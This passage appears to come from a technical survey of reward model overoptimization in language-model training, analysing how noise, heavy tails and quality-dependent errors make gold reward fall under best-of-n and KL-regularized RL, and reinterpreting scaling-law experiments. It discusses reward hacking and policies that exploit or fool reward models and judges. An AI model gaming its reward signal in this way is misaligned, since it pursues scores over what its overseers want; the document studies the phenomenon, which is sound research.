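The example matters to Kwa and colleagues because their proof and Gao and colleagues' results seem to conflict. They had proved that light-tailed independent errors let the gold reward keep growing, and the reward models they examined appeared to be light-tailed, yet Gao and colleagues had seen the gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think dependence explains the fall, because a policy optimized for high error may write text with features that people dislike. But they infer this by elimination, and they mention two alternatives that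 have not been ruled out. A better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or the OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues used might have had heavier-tailed errors than open ones.

### Noise that is largest among poor responses

Gui and colleagues assume that the gold reward $V$ is bounded and that the error is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation $\sigma(V)$ that varies with $V$. They prove that if $\sigma$ is largest at one particular value of $V$, the gold reward of best-of-n converges to that value as n grows. If that value is below the average gold reward before selection, best-of-n does worse than a random draw for large n.

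To see why, compare how well different levels of quality explain a very high score $s$. For a response of quality $v$, the logarithm of the probability density at $s$ is, apart from terms that don't grow with $s$,

$$-\frac{s^2}{2\sigma(v)^2} + \frac{s\,v}{\sigma(v)^2}$$

The first term contains $s^2$ and depends on quality only through the amount of noise. The value of $v$ itself first appears in the second term, which grows only in proportion to $s$. Therefore, at high enough scores, the noisiest responses dominate regardless of how good they are. Halving the noise at every level of quality would postpone this but wouldn't change the limit.

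Gui and colleagues simulated noise whose standard deviation was about 7.4 times as large for the worst responses as for the best. They tested best-of-n with n up to 512 at six overall correlations between proxy and gold. At four of them, the gold reward declined by more than chance would explain. The largest drop was about 1.9 standard deviations of the gold reward and left best-of-n worse than random selection. When they reversed the pattern and made the best responses the noisiest, the gold reward was highest at n = 512 at all six correlations. The decline occurred even when the proxy ranked responses well overall. Rank accuracy, which measures how well the scores order responses in general, was 0.83 in one of the failing cases.

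Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same weakness, because the factor that cancels for independent noise now varies with quality. The ideal policy multiplies the starting share of responses with gold reward $V$ by

$$e^{\lambda V}\,E[e^{\lambda X} \mid V] = e^{\lambda V + \lambda^2 \sigma(V)^2/2}$$

where $\lambda$ is again the inverse of the penalty's strength. As the penalty weakens, the noise term grows with $\lambda^2$ and the quality term only with $\lambda$. For any kind of error, as long as the optimum exists, the slope of the average gold reward as $\lambda$ increases is

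$$\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(V, U) = \mathrm{Var}_\lambda(V) + \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(V, X)$$

with the variance and covariances taken over the optimized policy's responses. The gold reward falls when those responses link overrating to poor quality strongly enough to outweigh the variance of quality.

The same errors can harm best-of-n more than KL-regularized optimization. In the counterexample of Kwa and colleagues, the exact KL-regularized optimum falls only from about 0.46 to 0.43 before it recovers, while best-of-n loses more than 40% of its peak.

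### Competition between right and wrong answers

When every answer is either right or wrong, the dependence reduces to a comparison of two score distributions. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, start from the observation that best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. With two draws, the outcome depends on which kind usually scores higher. With many draws, it depends on which kind produces more extreme scores. Together these give four typical patterns:

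| | Right answers have the stronger upper tail | Wrong answers have the stronger upper tail |
|---|---|---|
| A right answer usually outscores a wrong one | Accuracy keeps rising | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| A wrong answer usually outscores a right one | Accuracy falls, then rises | Accuracy keeps falling |

Suppose that the scores are normally distributed, with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ for right answers and $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ for wrong ones. If right answers score higher on average ($\mu_c > \mu_w$) but the scores of wrong answers spread more widely ($\sigma_w > \sigma_c$), accuracy first rises with the number of draws and then falls toward zero. Yano and colleagues often found this combination in the scores of real reward models.

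The highest of n normal scores is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$. Setting the two maxima equal gives the number of draws at which the best wrong answer catches up:

$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.25, $n^*$ is $e^8$, or about 3,000. If the standard deviations differ by 0.5 instead, $n^*$ is about 7, and if they differ by 0.125, it is about 80 trillion. Two reward models that look almost equally good could therefore fail at very different values of $n$, or one of them might never fail in practice.

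In simulations by Yano and colleagues, the formula agreed well with the best n. But they describe $n^*$ as an approximate crossover, not the exact optimum, and the two can be far apart. If half of the answers are right and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, direct calculation gives a peak accuracy of about 74% near n = 35. Accuracy is still about 64% at n = 3,000 and doesn't fall below 50% until n is about 60,000. The formula leaves out the chance variation in the two maxima, and its approximation to them improves only slowly as n grows.

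This model also limits what anyone can learn from scores without gold labels. Best-of-n keeps improving when right answers have the heavier tail, even if the scores as a whole are heavy-tailed. The scores as a whole can also look normal, and therefore harmless, even though wrong answers have a wider distribution.

### Dependence without a decline

Some kinds of dependence are harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow any covariance between a gold reward and an error that are jointly normal. At high proxy rewards, the expected gold reward then grows in proportion to the proxy reward, with slope

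$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Cov}(V,X)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(V,X)}$$

With the earlier variances of 1 and 0.25, a covariance of 0.2 lowers the slope from 0.8 to 0.73, and a covariance of −0.2 raises it to 0.94. Negative covariance raises the slope here because the reward model tends to underrate good responses, so a response that still scores highly is probably very good. The slope is always positive if the gold reward has a larger variance than the error.

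Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome "benign" Goodhart. The correlation between proxy and gold goes to zero among the top-scoring responses, but the gold reward still grows without limit. In the "weak" form, the expected gold reward stays below its maximum, and in the "strong" form it falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead defined "weak" and "strong" by the correlation among the top-scoring responses.

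Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence between goal and error doesn't change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed. Their proof covers only the jointly normal case, where the expected gold reward is a straight line and so can't rise and then fall. The examples with varying noise are light-tailed but not jointly normal, so they don't contradict the proof.

Their example of the strong form has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger for worse responses, and a gold reward that has an exponential distribution with mean 1. As the score threshold rises, the average gold reward of the responses above it goes to zero, the worst possible value, whereas with independent errors it would return to 1. They find that the fall is faster when the error's tail is lighter, but this depends on measuring optimization by the threshold, because a lighter tail also makes responses above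 a high threshold rarer. If we instead measure optimization by the share of responses kept, then far enough into the tail the top one in N responses have an average gold reward of about 1/N, whatever the tail's exponent.

### Reading the calibration curve

For best-of-n, the calibration curve $Q(u)$ summarizes all these kinds of dependence. The gold reward is a weighted average of the curve whether or not the errors are independent, because the weights come only from the winner's rank. All n draws fall below rank $u$ with probability $u^n$, so the weight at rank $u$ is the density $n u^{n-1}$. At n = 64, half of the weight is on the top 1.1% of responses.

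Gui and colleagues also work out what one more draw adds:

$$V_{n+1} - V_n = \int_0^1 u^n (1-u)\, dQ(u)$$

The new draw changes the outcome only if it beats the current winner. The result then changes by the difference in $Q$ between their ranks. The weight $u^n(1-u)$ is the probability that the old winner is below rank $u$ and the new draw is above it. Because this weight can't be negative, best-of-n can decline only if the curve falls somewhere.

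The weight is largest at $u = n/(n+1)$, so the effect of a hundredth draw depends mainly on the slope of the curve near the 99th percentile. A decline at large n therefore requires the curve to turn down at high percentiles. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, the curve peaks near the 97.5th percentile, where about 75% of answers are right, which is consistent with a best n of about 35.

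A turn in the calibration curve doesn't guarantee a decline in gold reward, because the averaging can smooth out the turn. But if the calibration curve has a single peak, so does the gold reward of best-of-n, and the best n is the first one at which another draw doesn't help. The gold reward curve for a set of prompts may be more complicated, for example if gold reward peaks early on easy prompts and late on hard ones.

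### One curve, several causes

The calibration curve shows where selection becomes harmful but not why. Take the same example again, and suppose that the answers are programs. There are at least three reasons why the scores of wrong programs might spread more widely:

- *Noise.* Few training comparisons involved wrong programs, so their scores depend heavily on which comparisons the reward model happened to see.
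- *A spurious feature.* The reward model favours programs with many comments, and the amount of commenting varies more among wrong programs than among right ones.
- *Out-of-distribution failure.* Some wrong programs are unlike anything in the training data, and the reward model extrapolates to scores that are much too high or much too low.

All three causes can produce exactly the same joint distribution of score and correctness. When they do, they also give the same calibration curve, the same gold reward for best-of-n at every n, and the same gold reward for the ideal policy at every strength of the KL penalty. No amount of data on scores and correctness from the starting policy could then tell them apart.

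Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the reward as a weighted sum of a response's true acceptability and a spurious feature, which people's choices rewarded but which has no real connection with acceptability. Adding the feature multiplies each quality level's share in the KL-regularized optimum by a factor that depends only on how the feature varies among responses of that quality. This factor has the same form as the factor $E[e^{\lambda X} \mid V]$ for noise, so the formula is the same whether the varying quantity is the number of comments, random error or bad extrapolation.

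Gui and colleagues encountered this ambiguity in an experiment. They had a language model write 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and scored them with the reward model Tulu-3 8B. When the reward model received both question and answer, accuracy peaked at n = 64 and did not decline significantly afterward. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell 6 percentage points by n = 256. The calibration curve changed accordingly, with the top-scoring 1% of answers going from 5.4 points more accurate than average to 3.1 points less accurate.

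The reward model may be unable to judge an answer without its question, but the missing question can't fully explain the decline. When Gui and colleagues kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with a fixed placeholder, there was no longer a significant decline. The altered format may therefore have contributed. The change in the curve was compatible with either cause, so they needed a further intervention on the input to find this out.

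### Regressional or extremal?

Noise that varies with quality doesn't fit neatly into the four categories. It can be called regressional because the only problem is that selection favours overrated responses. In the counterexample of Kwa and colleagues, the reward model is unbiased at every level of quality, and best-of-n only picks from responses that the starting policy already writes. Averaging several reward models with independent errors, the usual remedy for noise, would also help for a while, because it would shrink the errors in the noisy band and move the decline to a larger n.

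On the other hand, the relation between proxy and gold reverses at high scores. A trend fitted to ordinary responses would predict further gains where the gold reward falls, which matches Manheim and Garrabrant's description of extremal Goodhart. Garrabrant also says that in the regressional form the highest scorer is still the best bet, and that is not true here. The mechanism could still be extremal even though only selection is involved, since Garrabrant's own extremal example, with points confined to a ball, involves only selection from a fixed distribution.

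One reading classifies by where the error comes from, and the other by what happens to the relation at the top. The source of the error is the more useful criterion for explaining overoptimization because it determines what would fix the problem. Suppose we train several reward models on different samples of the same kind of comparison. If they overrate different poor responses, the error is noise, and "regressional" is the better label even though the gold reward falls. If they all overrate the same poor responses, more such comparisons won't help, and the cause is more likely extremal or causal.

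Under this reading, Gao and colleagues' claim that regressional Goodhart can't reduce the gold reward holds for the independent noise they analysed but not for noise in general. Noise could also make the gold reward fall below its starting level if the noise is larger for poor responses.

### No guarantee at larger n

As with rare heavy-tailed noise, a gold reward that rises throughout an experiment might still fall later, whatever the source of the errors. Gui and colleagues show that if two calibration curves differ only in the top fraction $\delta$ of ranks, the resulting gold rewards of best-of-n differ by at most $1 - (1-\delta)^n$ times the range of the gold reward. This is no more than $n\delta$ times the range, so a defect in the top $\delta$ has little effect until n approaches $1/\delta$.

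For any finite range of n and any margin of error, some calibration curve matches the observed results within that margin and still produces a decline at some larger n. For example, suppose the highest-scoring 1 in 100,000 answers are all wrong. They lower the accuracy of best-of-1,000 by at most one percentage point, but at n = 1,000,000 accuracy is close to zero.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, go further and argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because the true goal has no exact mathematical statement and the distribution of the error is therefore unknown. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. The difficulty is serious for open-ended goals, but the argument is too strong where a gold reward is available. With 1,000 checked answers per problem, on enough problems, a developer can estimate the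 accuracy of best-of-n for every n up to 1,000 and choose the best n in that range. The results of Gui and colleagues only rule out extrapolating to larger n.

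## Controlled experiments: gold-reward curves and how they were interpreted

Many kinds of error can make gold reward rise and then fall, so a measured curve needs interpretation before it can support any one mechanism. Gao and colleagues made the first explicit attempt at this interpretation by fitting simple formulas to gold-reward curves and assigning their terms to Goodhart mechanisms. The formulas describe the curves well, but the experiments support the assignment much less strongly.

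### The design

Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models that they had first trained to follow instructions by imitating human demonstrations. The policy usually had 1.2 billion parameters. The gold reward came from a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT. The proxy reward models ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They were trained on pairs of responses that the policy wrote to the same prompts, with the better response in each pair labelled by the gold model. Of the 100,000 comparisons, a tenth were reserved for validation.

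Gao and colleagues always labeled the response with the higher gold-model score as preferred, even when the two scores were nearly tied. They also tried sampling the labels with probabilities that depended on the scores, but this gave noisier results. They then optimized the policy against each proxy, using best-of-n with n up to 60,000 and PPO without a KL penalty.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 sampling selected "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. From 100 to 1,000 draws, the selected answer was a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. At 30,000 draws it was a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model evidently makes mistakes too, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

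### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the starting policy by $d = \sqrt{D_{KL}}$ and set the starting policy's average gold reward to zero. These formulas fitted the gold reward best:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. For best-of-n, $\alpha$ is the slope at the start, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the curve bends down. The slope at distance $d$ is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which is zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Substituting this into the formula gives a peak gold reward of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The same steps work for reinforcement learning:

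| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |
| KL divergence there, relative to the peak | 4 times | about 7.4 times |

For example, if best-of-n has $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.15$, the gold reward peaks at 0.6 when $d = 2$, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 draws. The gain would fall to zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million draws. A fall below the starting level would rule out independent noise, but with these values no experiment could draw enough samples to observe one. The formula can't hold for arbitrarily large $d$, because it predicts an unlimited loss, whereas best-of-n can only return responses that the starting policy writes.

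Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after trying several. Its slope is infinite at zero, so it is probably wrong near the start, but replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1 + d)$ made it extrapolate much worse.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) refitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. GPT-4 compared the policy's summaries with reference summaries, and the win rate served as the gold reward. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about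 equally well, so the logarithm is not essential. Since the formula also fits methods that never query a reward model, a good fit is not evidence for a particular kind of reward model error.

### The attribution

Gao and colleagues start from the normal noise model's prediction that the gold reward rises in proportion to the proxy reward but more slowly. In their experiments, the proxy reward was roughly linear in $d$, so they interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and $\alpha$ as the amount of regressional Goodhart.

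Noise of this kind can't make the gold reward fall, so the $\beta$ term needs another source. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* expects that source to be mostly extremal Goodhart, because optimization moves the responses out of the reward model's training distribution. The paper also expects causal Goodhart to behave like regressional Goodhart and so appear in the slope, and it assumes that adversarial Goodhart is absent. It therefore predicts that repeatedly retraining the reward model during optimization reduces only the extremal part.

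Under the noise model, a reward that is linear in $d$ is a natural baseline. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of $n$ scores is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$ and the KL divergence grows like $\log n$, so the proxy reward is approximately proportional to $d$. For the ideal KL-regularized policy, it is exactly $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma d$. With independent normal noise, the gold reward is a fixed fraction of the proxy reward, so $\beta$ would be close to zero.

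### Does the gap in slopes measure noise?

The regressional part of this interpretation requires the proxy reward to have a definite slope, but Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. Under best-of-n, the proxy reward curve looked linear but bent slightly downward, and a straight line fit it poorly.

The gap between the slopes also depends on the scale of the proxy. After the experiments, Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy so that its score differences best predicted the gold model's preferences. In the earlier example, the gold reward has variance 1, the independent normal noise has variance 0.25, and the average gold reward at a given proxy reward is 0.8 times that proxy reward. The best rescaling multiplies the proxy reward by about 0.75, which nearly closes the gap even though the noise is just as large as before. Any gap that remains after such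 a rescaling probably has some other source.

For reinforcement learning, the size of the gap depends on the unit of KL divergence. Measuring KL in bits instead of nats multiplies $d$ by about 1.2, which divides the proxy's slope by the same factor. Because of the logarithm, it also moves part of the $\beta$ term into $\alpha$. The measured "amount of regressional Goodhart" would therefore change relative to the proxy's slope, even though the policy and reward model stayed the same.

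The labels in this experiment followed the gold model exactly, so none of the proxy's error came from inconsistent labelling. The error arose because the proxy learned from a limited number of comparisons, in a particular order, and often had far fewer parameters than the gold model. Under the earlier test, only the part of this error that would change if the proxy were retrained on other comparisons is noise. The rest is systematic, because a small proxy would still fail to represent some of what the gold model responds to.

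### What a positive β excludes

A positive $\beta$ shows that the curve bends down. If the peak also lies inside the measured range, the gold reward fell, and that drop rules out the noise model that Gao and colleagues analysed, but not independent heavy-tailed noise or normally distributed noise that is larger for poor responses.

The proxy curve makes heavy-tailed errors unlikely, however. Suppose the gold reward is normal and the independent errors have a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and half the gold reward's standard deviation. Between n = 1,000 and n = 60,000, the average proxy reward would more than triple, while $d$ would increase by only 30%. Gao and colleagues saw no such acceleration. This counts against a possibility that Kwa and colleagues had not ruled out, that the OpenAI reward models had heavier-tailed errors than open models. Errors that depend on the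 response are a better explanation, but they include unequal noise as well as extremal and causal errors.

If the gold reward levels off without falling, a positive $\beta$ may not indicate any reward model error. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and examined its scores for 8,192 responses to each of four prompts. All four distributions were skewed toward low scores, so their upper tails were shorter than a normal distribution's. With such a gold reward, even a perfect reward model gives diminishing gains as $d$ increases, and a quadratic fit may produce a positive $\beta$ from this curvature alone.

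*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also infers mechanisms from the shapes of gold-reward curves. It used best-of-n to optimize against a set of proxies, then measured the results with different gold models. With one gold model, the gold reward hardly fell, which the paper interprets as a sign that regressional Goodhart dominated. With another, it fell for nearly all the proxies, and the paper suggests "more complex" Goodhart effects. But noise can also cause a fall, and a curve that doesn't fall may end before an extremal error matters. The comparison does show that overoptimization depends on the gold model as well as the proxy.

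*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same rise and fall when the proxy was a rubric, a list of criteria for judging a response. In a medical task, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. Gao and colleagues' explanation for $\beta$ doesn't carry over directly, because a rubric isn't fitted to a set of comparisons that the policy's responses could become unlike. A model that applies the rubric may still judge unfamiliar responses badly, though.

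### Best-of-n on familiar responses

The extremal reading is particularly hard to apply to best-of-n because the policy that wrote the training pairs also writes the candidates, so no candidate comes from a new distribution. Selection changes only which candidates win. Of the up to 180,000 responses in the 90,000 training comparisons, about 180 would be in the top thousandth by proxy reward, but only three would be as extreme as the typical winner of 60,000 draws, and these would answer different prompts.

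"Out of distribution" can therefore only mean "rare" here. This still fits *Embedded Agency*, which describes optimizing too hard as moving outside the range of typical outputs. But a reward model's training data covers rare responses least, so its scores for them also depend most on which comparisons that data included. A decline in gold reward under best-of-n could come from poor extrapolation or from noise that is larger among rare responses. Retraining the proxy on different comparisons would help distinguish these explanations.

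Best-of-n gives firmer evidence against adversarial Goodhart in the strong sense, because the policy never receives a score and so can't have learned anything about the reward model. This would hold even for a much more capable policy. Adversarial Goodhart in the weak sense remains possible, because drawing 60,000 responses and keeping the one with the highest score is a search for inputs that fool the reward model.

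In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) analyse how selecting from a fixed policy can produce such curves. They describe the same four patterns that Yano and colleagues found for right and wrong answers. They state a theorem that any bounded gold reward gives one of these patterns, but the theorem needs a further condition, because rare, large errors can make the gold reward rise, dip and rise again.

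The decline is also not universal. Gui and colleagues gave four public reward models both the question and the answer on two sets of mathematics problems, and found no statistically supported decline for any of the models up to n = 256. Across 65 combinations of reward model and task, failures like those on MBPP+ were rare and all occurred in code generation.

### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

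If unfamiliar responses are the main cause of the decline, the decline should be larger under PPO than under best-of-n, because only PPO can make such responses common.

Gao and colleagues found that PPO both improved and overoptimized more slowly than best-of-n sampling as KL divergence increased. But this is mostly because PPO used more KL, which grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

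Comparing the two methods at equal proxy reward is more informative, and their curves looked much more alike on that basis. PPO had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first but then reached a higher gold-reward peak. The similarity suggests that much of the decline comes from errors the reward model already makes on the starting policy's responses. It also counts against any explanation that depends on the policy learning from the reward model. But similar average curves don't prove that the two methods exploited the same errors.

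PPO's higher peak may not generalize. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) compared PPO with best-of-n on mathematics, science and coding benchmarks, using the same reward model, and found that PPO's gains were much smaller. They measured benchmark accuracy rather than gold-model scores, and they attributed the gap to policy training that could still be improved.

The two formulas raise a problem for the attribution. Independent normal noise should give a straight line in $d$ under both best-of-n and ideal KL-regularized training, but the same reward models gave a quadratic under best-of-n and a logarithmic form under reinforcement learning. So $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must at least partly describe the optimizer.

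### Are the effects separable?

When Gao and colleagues announced their results in a forum thread, a commenter objected to the interpretation of the terms and saw no reason why Goodhart effects should separate so neatly. A co-author replied that at least some regressional Goodhart can be separated cleanly, when the proxy is the gold reward plus noise that meets the assumptions of their proof, but agreed that "the rest is a bit blurry".

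The commenter's objection is correct for noise in general. In the example where the reward model makes random errors only on mediocre responses, the gold reward initially rises more slowly than the proxy and later falls. Fitting these curves would give a gap between the slopes and a positive $\beta$. Under Gao and colleagues' interpretation, this would indicate both regressional and extremal Goodhart, even though the example has only one source of error.

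The reply is right about the restricted noise model, but only in theory. Measuring the separable part in an experiment requires knowing that some component of the error is independent of quality, and a curve of averages doesn't show this.

### Larger reward models and more data

Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the reward model while holding the policy and the data constant. As the reward model grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly for both methods, approximately logarithmically with the number of parameters. They interpret this as a steady improvement in robustness, which fits their view that $\beta$ mostly reflects extremal Goodhart. But less noise would also lower $\beta$ if the noise varies with quality.

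For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ worked for every reward model size. At $d = 1$ the logarithm in the formula is zero and the gold reward equals $\alpha$, so a constant $\alpha$ only means that all the runs had gained about the same amount by 1 nat. This may be because small and large reward models score the first, easy improvements similarly. A constant $\alpha$ therefore doesn't have to mean that the regressional part hardly depends on the reward model, which would be strange if that part came from learning errors.

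A larger reward model might reduce the incentive to produce longer outputs. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making outputs longer, while lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's error is tied to length rather than random, but the comparison doesn't show whether that model extrapolated badly or relied on length throughout.

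More data also helped. Gao and colleagues' proxies were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and all of them improved with more. Training for four epochs instead of one didn't change the gold reward, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially, so the proxies were limited by the amount of data rather than by training time.

Aouad and colleagues measured this dependence more precisely. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and ran best-of-n with n up to 8,192. The highest gold reward each proxy could reach grew approximately with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain there. For the larger proxies, the square root was more clearly the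 better fit.

The new comparisons were of the same kind as the old ones, so at least part of the harmful error was learning error that ordinary data can remove. More data of the same kind would not remove a spurious correlation. Aouad and colleagues also added label noise by sampling each label with probabilities set by the gold scores. This reversed a third of the labels, but the peak still followed about the same law.

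Their theory treats responses as independent normal draws, and the comparisons provide limited information about them. This explains why the attainable gain is limited but not why the gold reward falls. In the proofs, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons, so a policy's expected gold reward equals its expected proxy reward. Further optimization against such a proxy would at worst fail to raise the gold reward. The gold reward can fall only if the reward model is overconfident about some responses, and the law for the peak doesn't explain why it would be.

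If ordinary learning error were the whole explanation, a reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons should predict how well it withstands optimization. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and training data, and found weak support for this. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* later found that higher accuracy generally went with better policies after optimization, but that reward models of similar accuracy could lead to very different results, which counts against the hypothesis.

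In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories, either directly or after written reasoning, and used the verdicts to train policies. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories, but the direct judges produced policies with higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight settings. Among reasoning judges taken from different points in training, one with 79.2% accuracy was better for training policies than a later one with 82.3%. Average accuracy evidently does not capture some errors that matter when a policy is optimized against the judge.

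### Errors shared with the gold model

All of these experiments measure a proxy's error only by its disagreement with the gold model. If the gold model rewards length or a confident tone, a proxy that learns the same preference makes no error by this measure. The design may therefore understate causal Goodhart in particular. Gao and colleagues mention that reward models may be substantially correlated with each other, and their proxies had the same GPT-3 architecture as the gold model.

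Raychev and colleagues may have found a case of this. In one setting, the policy with the highest gold rating began 94% of its stories with the same line. Their gold model was a direct judge from the same model family as the proxies, so it may have shared preferences with the direct judges. When another, larger judge compared the best policies from direct and reasoning judges, it preferred the direct judges' policies in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm that those policies were better.

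### The size of the policy

If a policy overoptimizes by deliberately manipulating its reward model, a more capable policy should be better at it. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same. They saw similar results with a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

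This surprised Gao and colleagues, who had thought a larger policy might overoptimize much sooner. One of their hypotheses is that RLHF resembles Bayesian updating from the starting policy, so a larger policy only has a better model of the human demonstrations. The result suggests that the gap between proxy and gold reward depends mainly on the reward model's errors, not on the policy's skill in finding them. That is evidence against strong adversarial Goodhart at this scale, but it doesn't help choose among the other mechanisms. The evidence covers only two policy sizes, and Gao and colleagues call it "very preliminary" in the forum post.

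Later studies partly agree. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against the same weak grader. A panel of reference graders rated the larger policies higher, but the proportion of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate for all three. Hou and colleagues found that larger policies, up to about 200 billion parameters, gained less from a fixed reward model, but this doesn't show whether they exploited it more.

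Other results suggest the opposite. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* used a fixed 4-billion-parameter judge to train policies of four sizes. When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, at around step 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. When the judge gave its verdict without reasoning first, the largest policy was still improving near the end of training. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) varied agents' capability in other reinforcement learning environments and found that more capable agents generally got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In some environments, the true reward dropped sharply beyond a critical model size.

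Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but say their curves don't identify a mechanism. They report the peaks by training step, while Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence. A large policy that changes more per step would peak at an earlier step even if it overoptimized at the same KL divergence as a smaller one. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the larger policy had a lower KL divergence after the same number of steps.

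## Measurements: how reward model errors are distributed

A gold-reward curve shows how much a reward model's errors lower the gold reward on average, but not how those errors are distributed. An experimenter can study the distribution more directly by scoring a large pool of responses and examining the spread of scores. If only proxy scores are available, the experimenter has to infer the error from them. Correctness labels show the error much more directly, because the experimenter can compare the scores of right and wrong answers.

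### The tails of proxy scores

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model and Starling 7B-alpha, for the heavy tails that their theorems require. They first had the models score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (words or pieces of words). Then they had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored those with Starling. The second test is more relevant because the theorems concern responses from the starting policy, which are not random tokens.

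They used two standard tools to judge how heavy the tails were. One is a Q-Q plot, which sorts the scores and plots each one against the value expected at that rank under a reference distribution. If the scores have the same shape as the reference, the points form a straight line. With an exponential reference, the right end of the plot flattens if the tail is light and keeps getting steeper if the tail is heavy.

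The Hill estimator takes the $k$ highest scores and averages the logarithm of their ratio to the next one down:

$$\hat\kappa = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \frac{u_{(i)}}{u_{(k+1)}}$$

If the tail follows a power law, $P(U > t) = t^{-a}$, the Hill estimator uses the $k$ largest samples to estimate $1/a$. Researchers usually plot the estimate for many values of $k$. The plot settles at a positive value if the tail is heavy, but keeps drifting toward zero as $k$ shrinks if the tail is light.

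Starling's scores for the Llama-written text looked approximately normal, with a longer tail on the low side. The exponential plot bent downward, and the Hill plot did not level off. The OpenAssistant model's scores for random tokens also looked normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, with one outlier on the exponential plot, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range. Kwa and colleagues considered this consistent with a light tail.

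That reading is reasonable, because the Hill estimator is hard to interpret for reward scores. It uses ratios of scores, which depend on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. For the top 1% of a large sample from a standard normal distribution, the estimate is about 0.13. Subtracting one standard deviation from every score raises it to about 0.21, which on its own would suggest a power law with an exponent near 5. The shift stops mattering far enough into a true power-law tail, but 30,000 scores may not reach that far.

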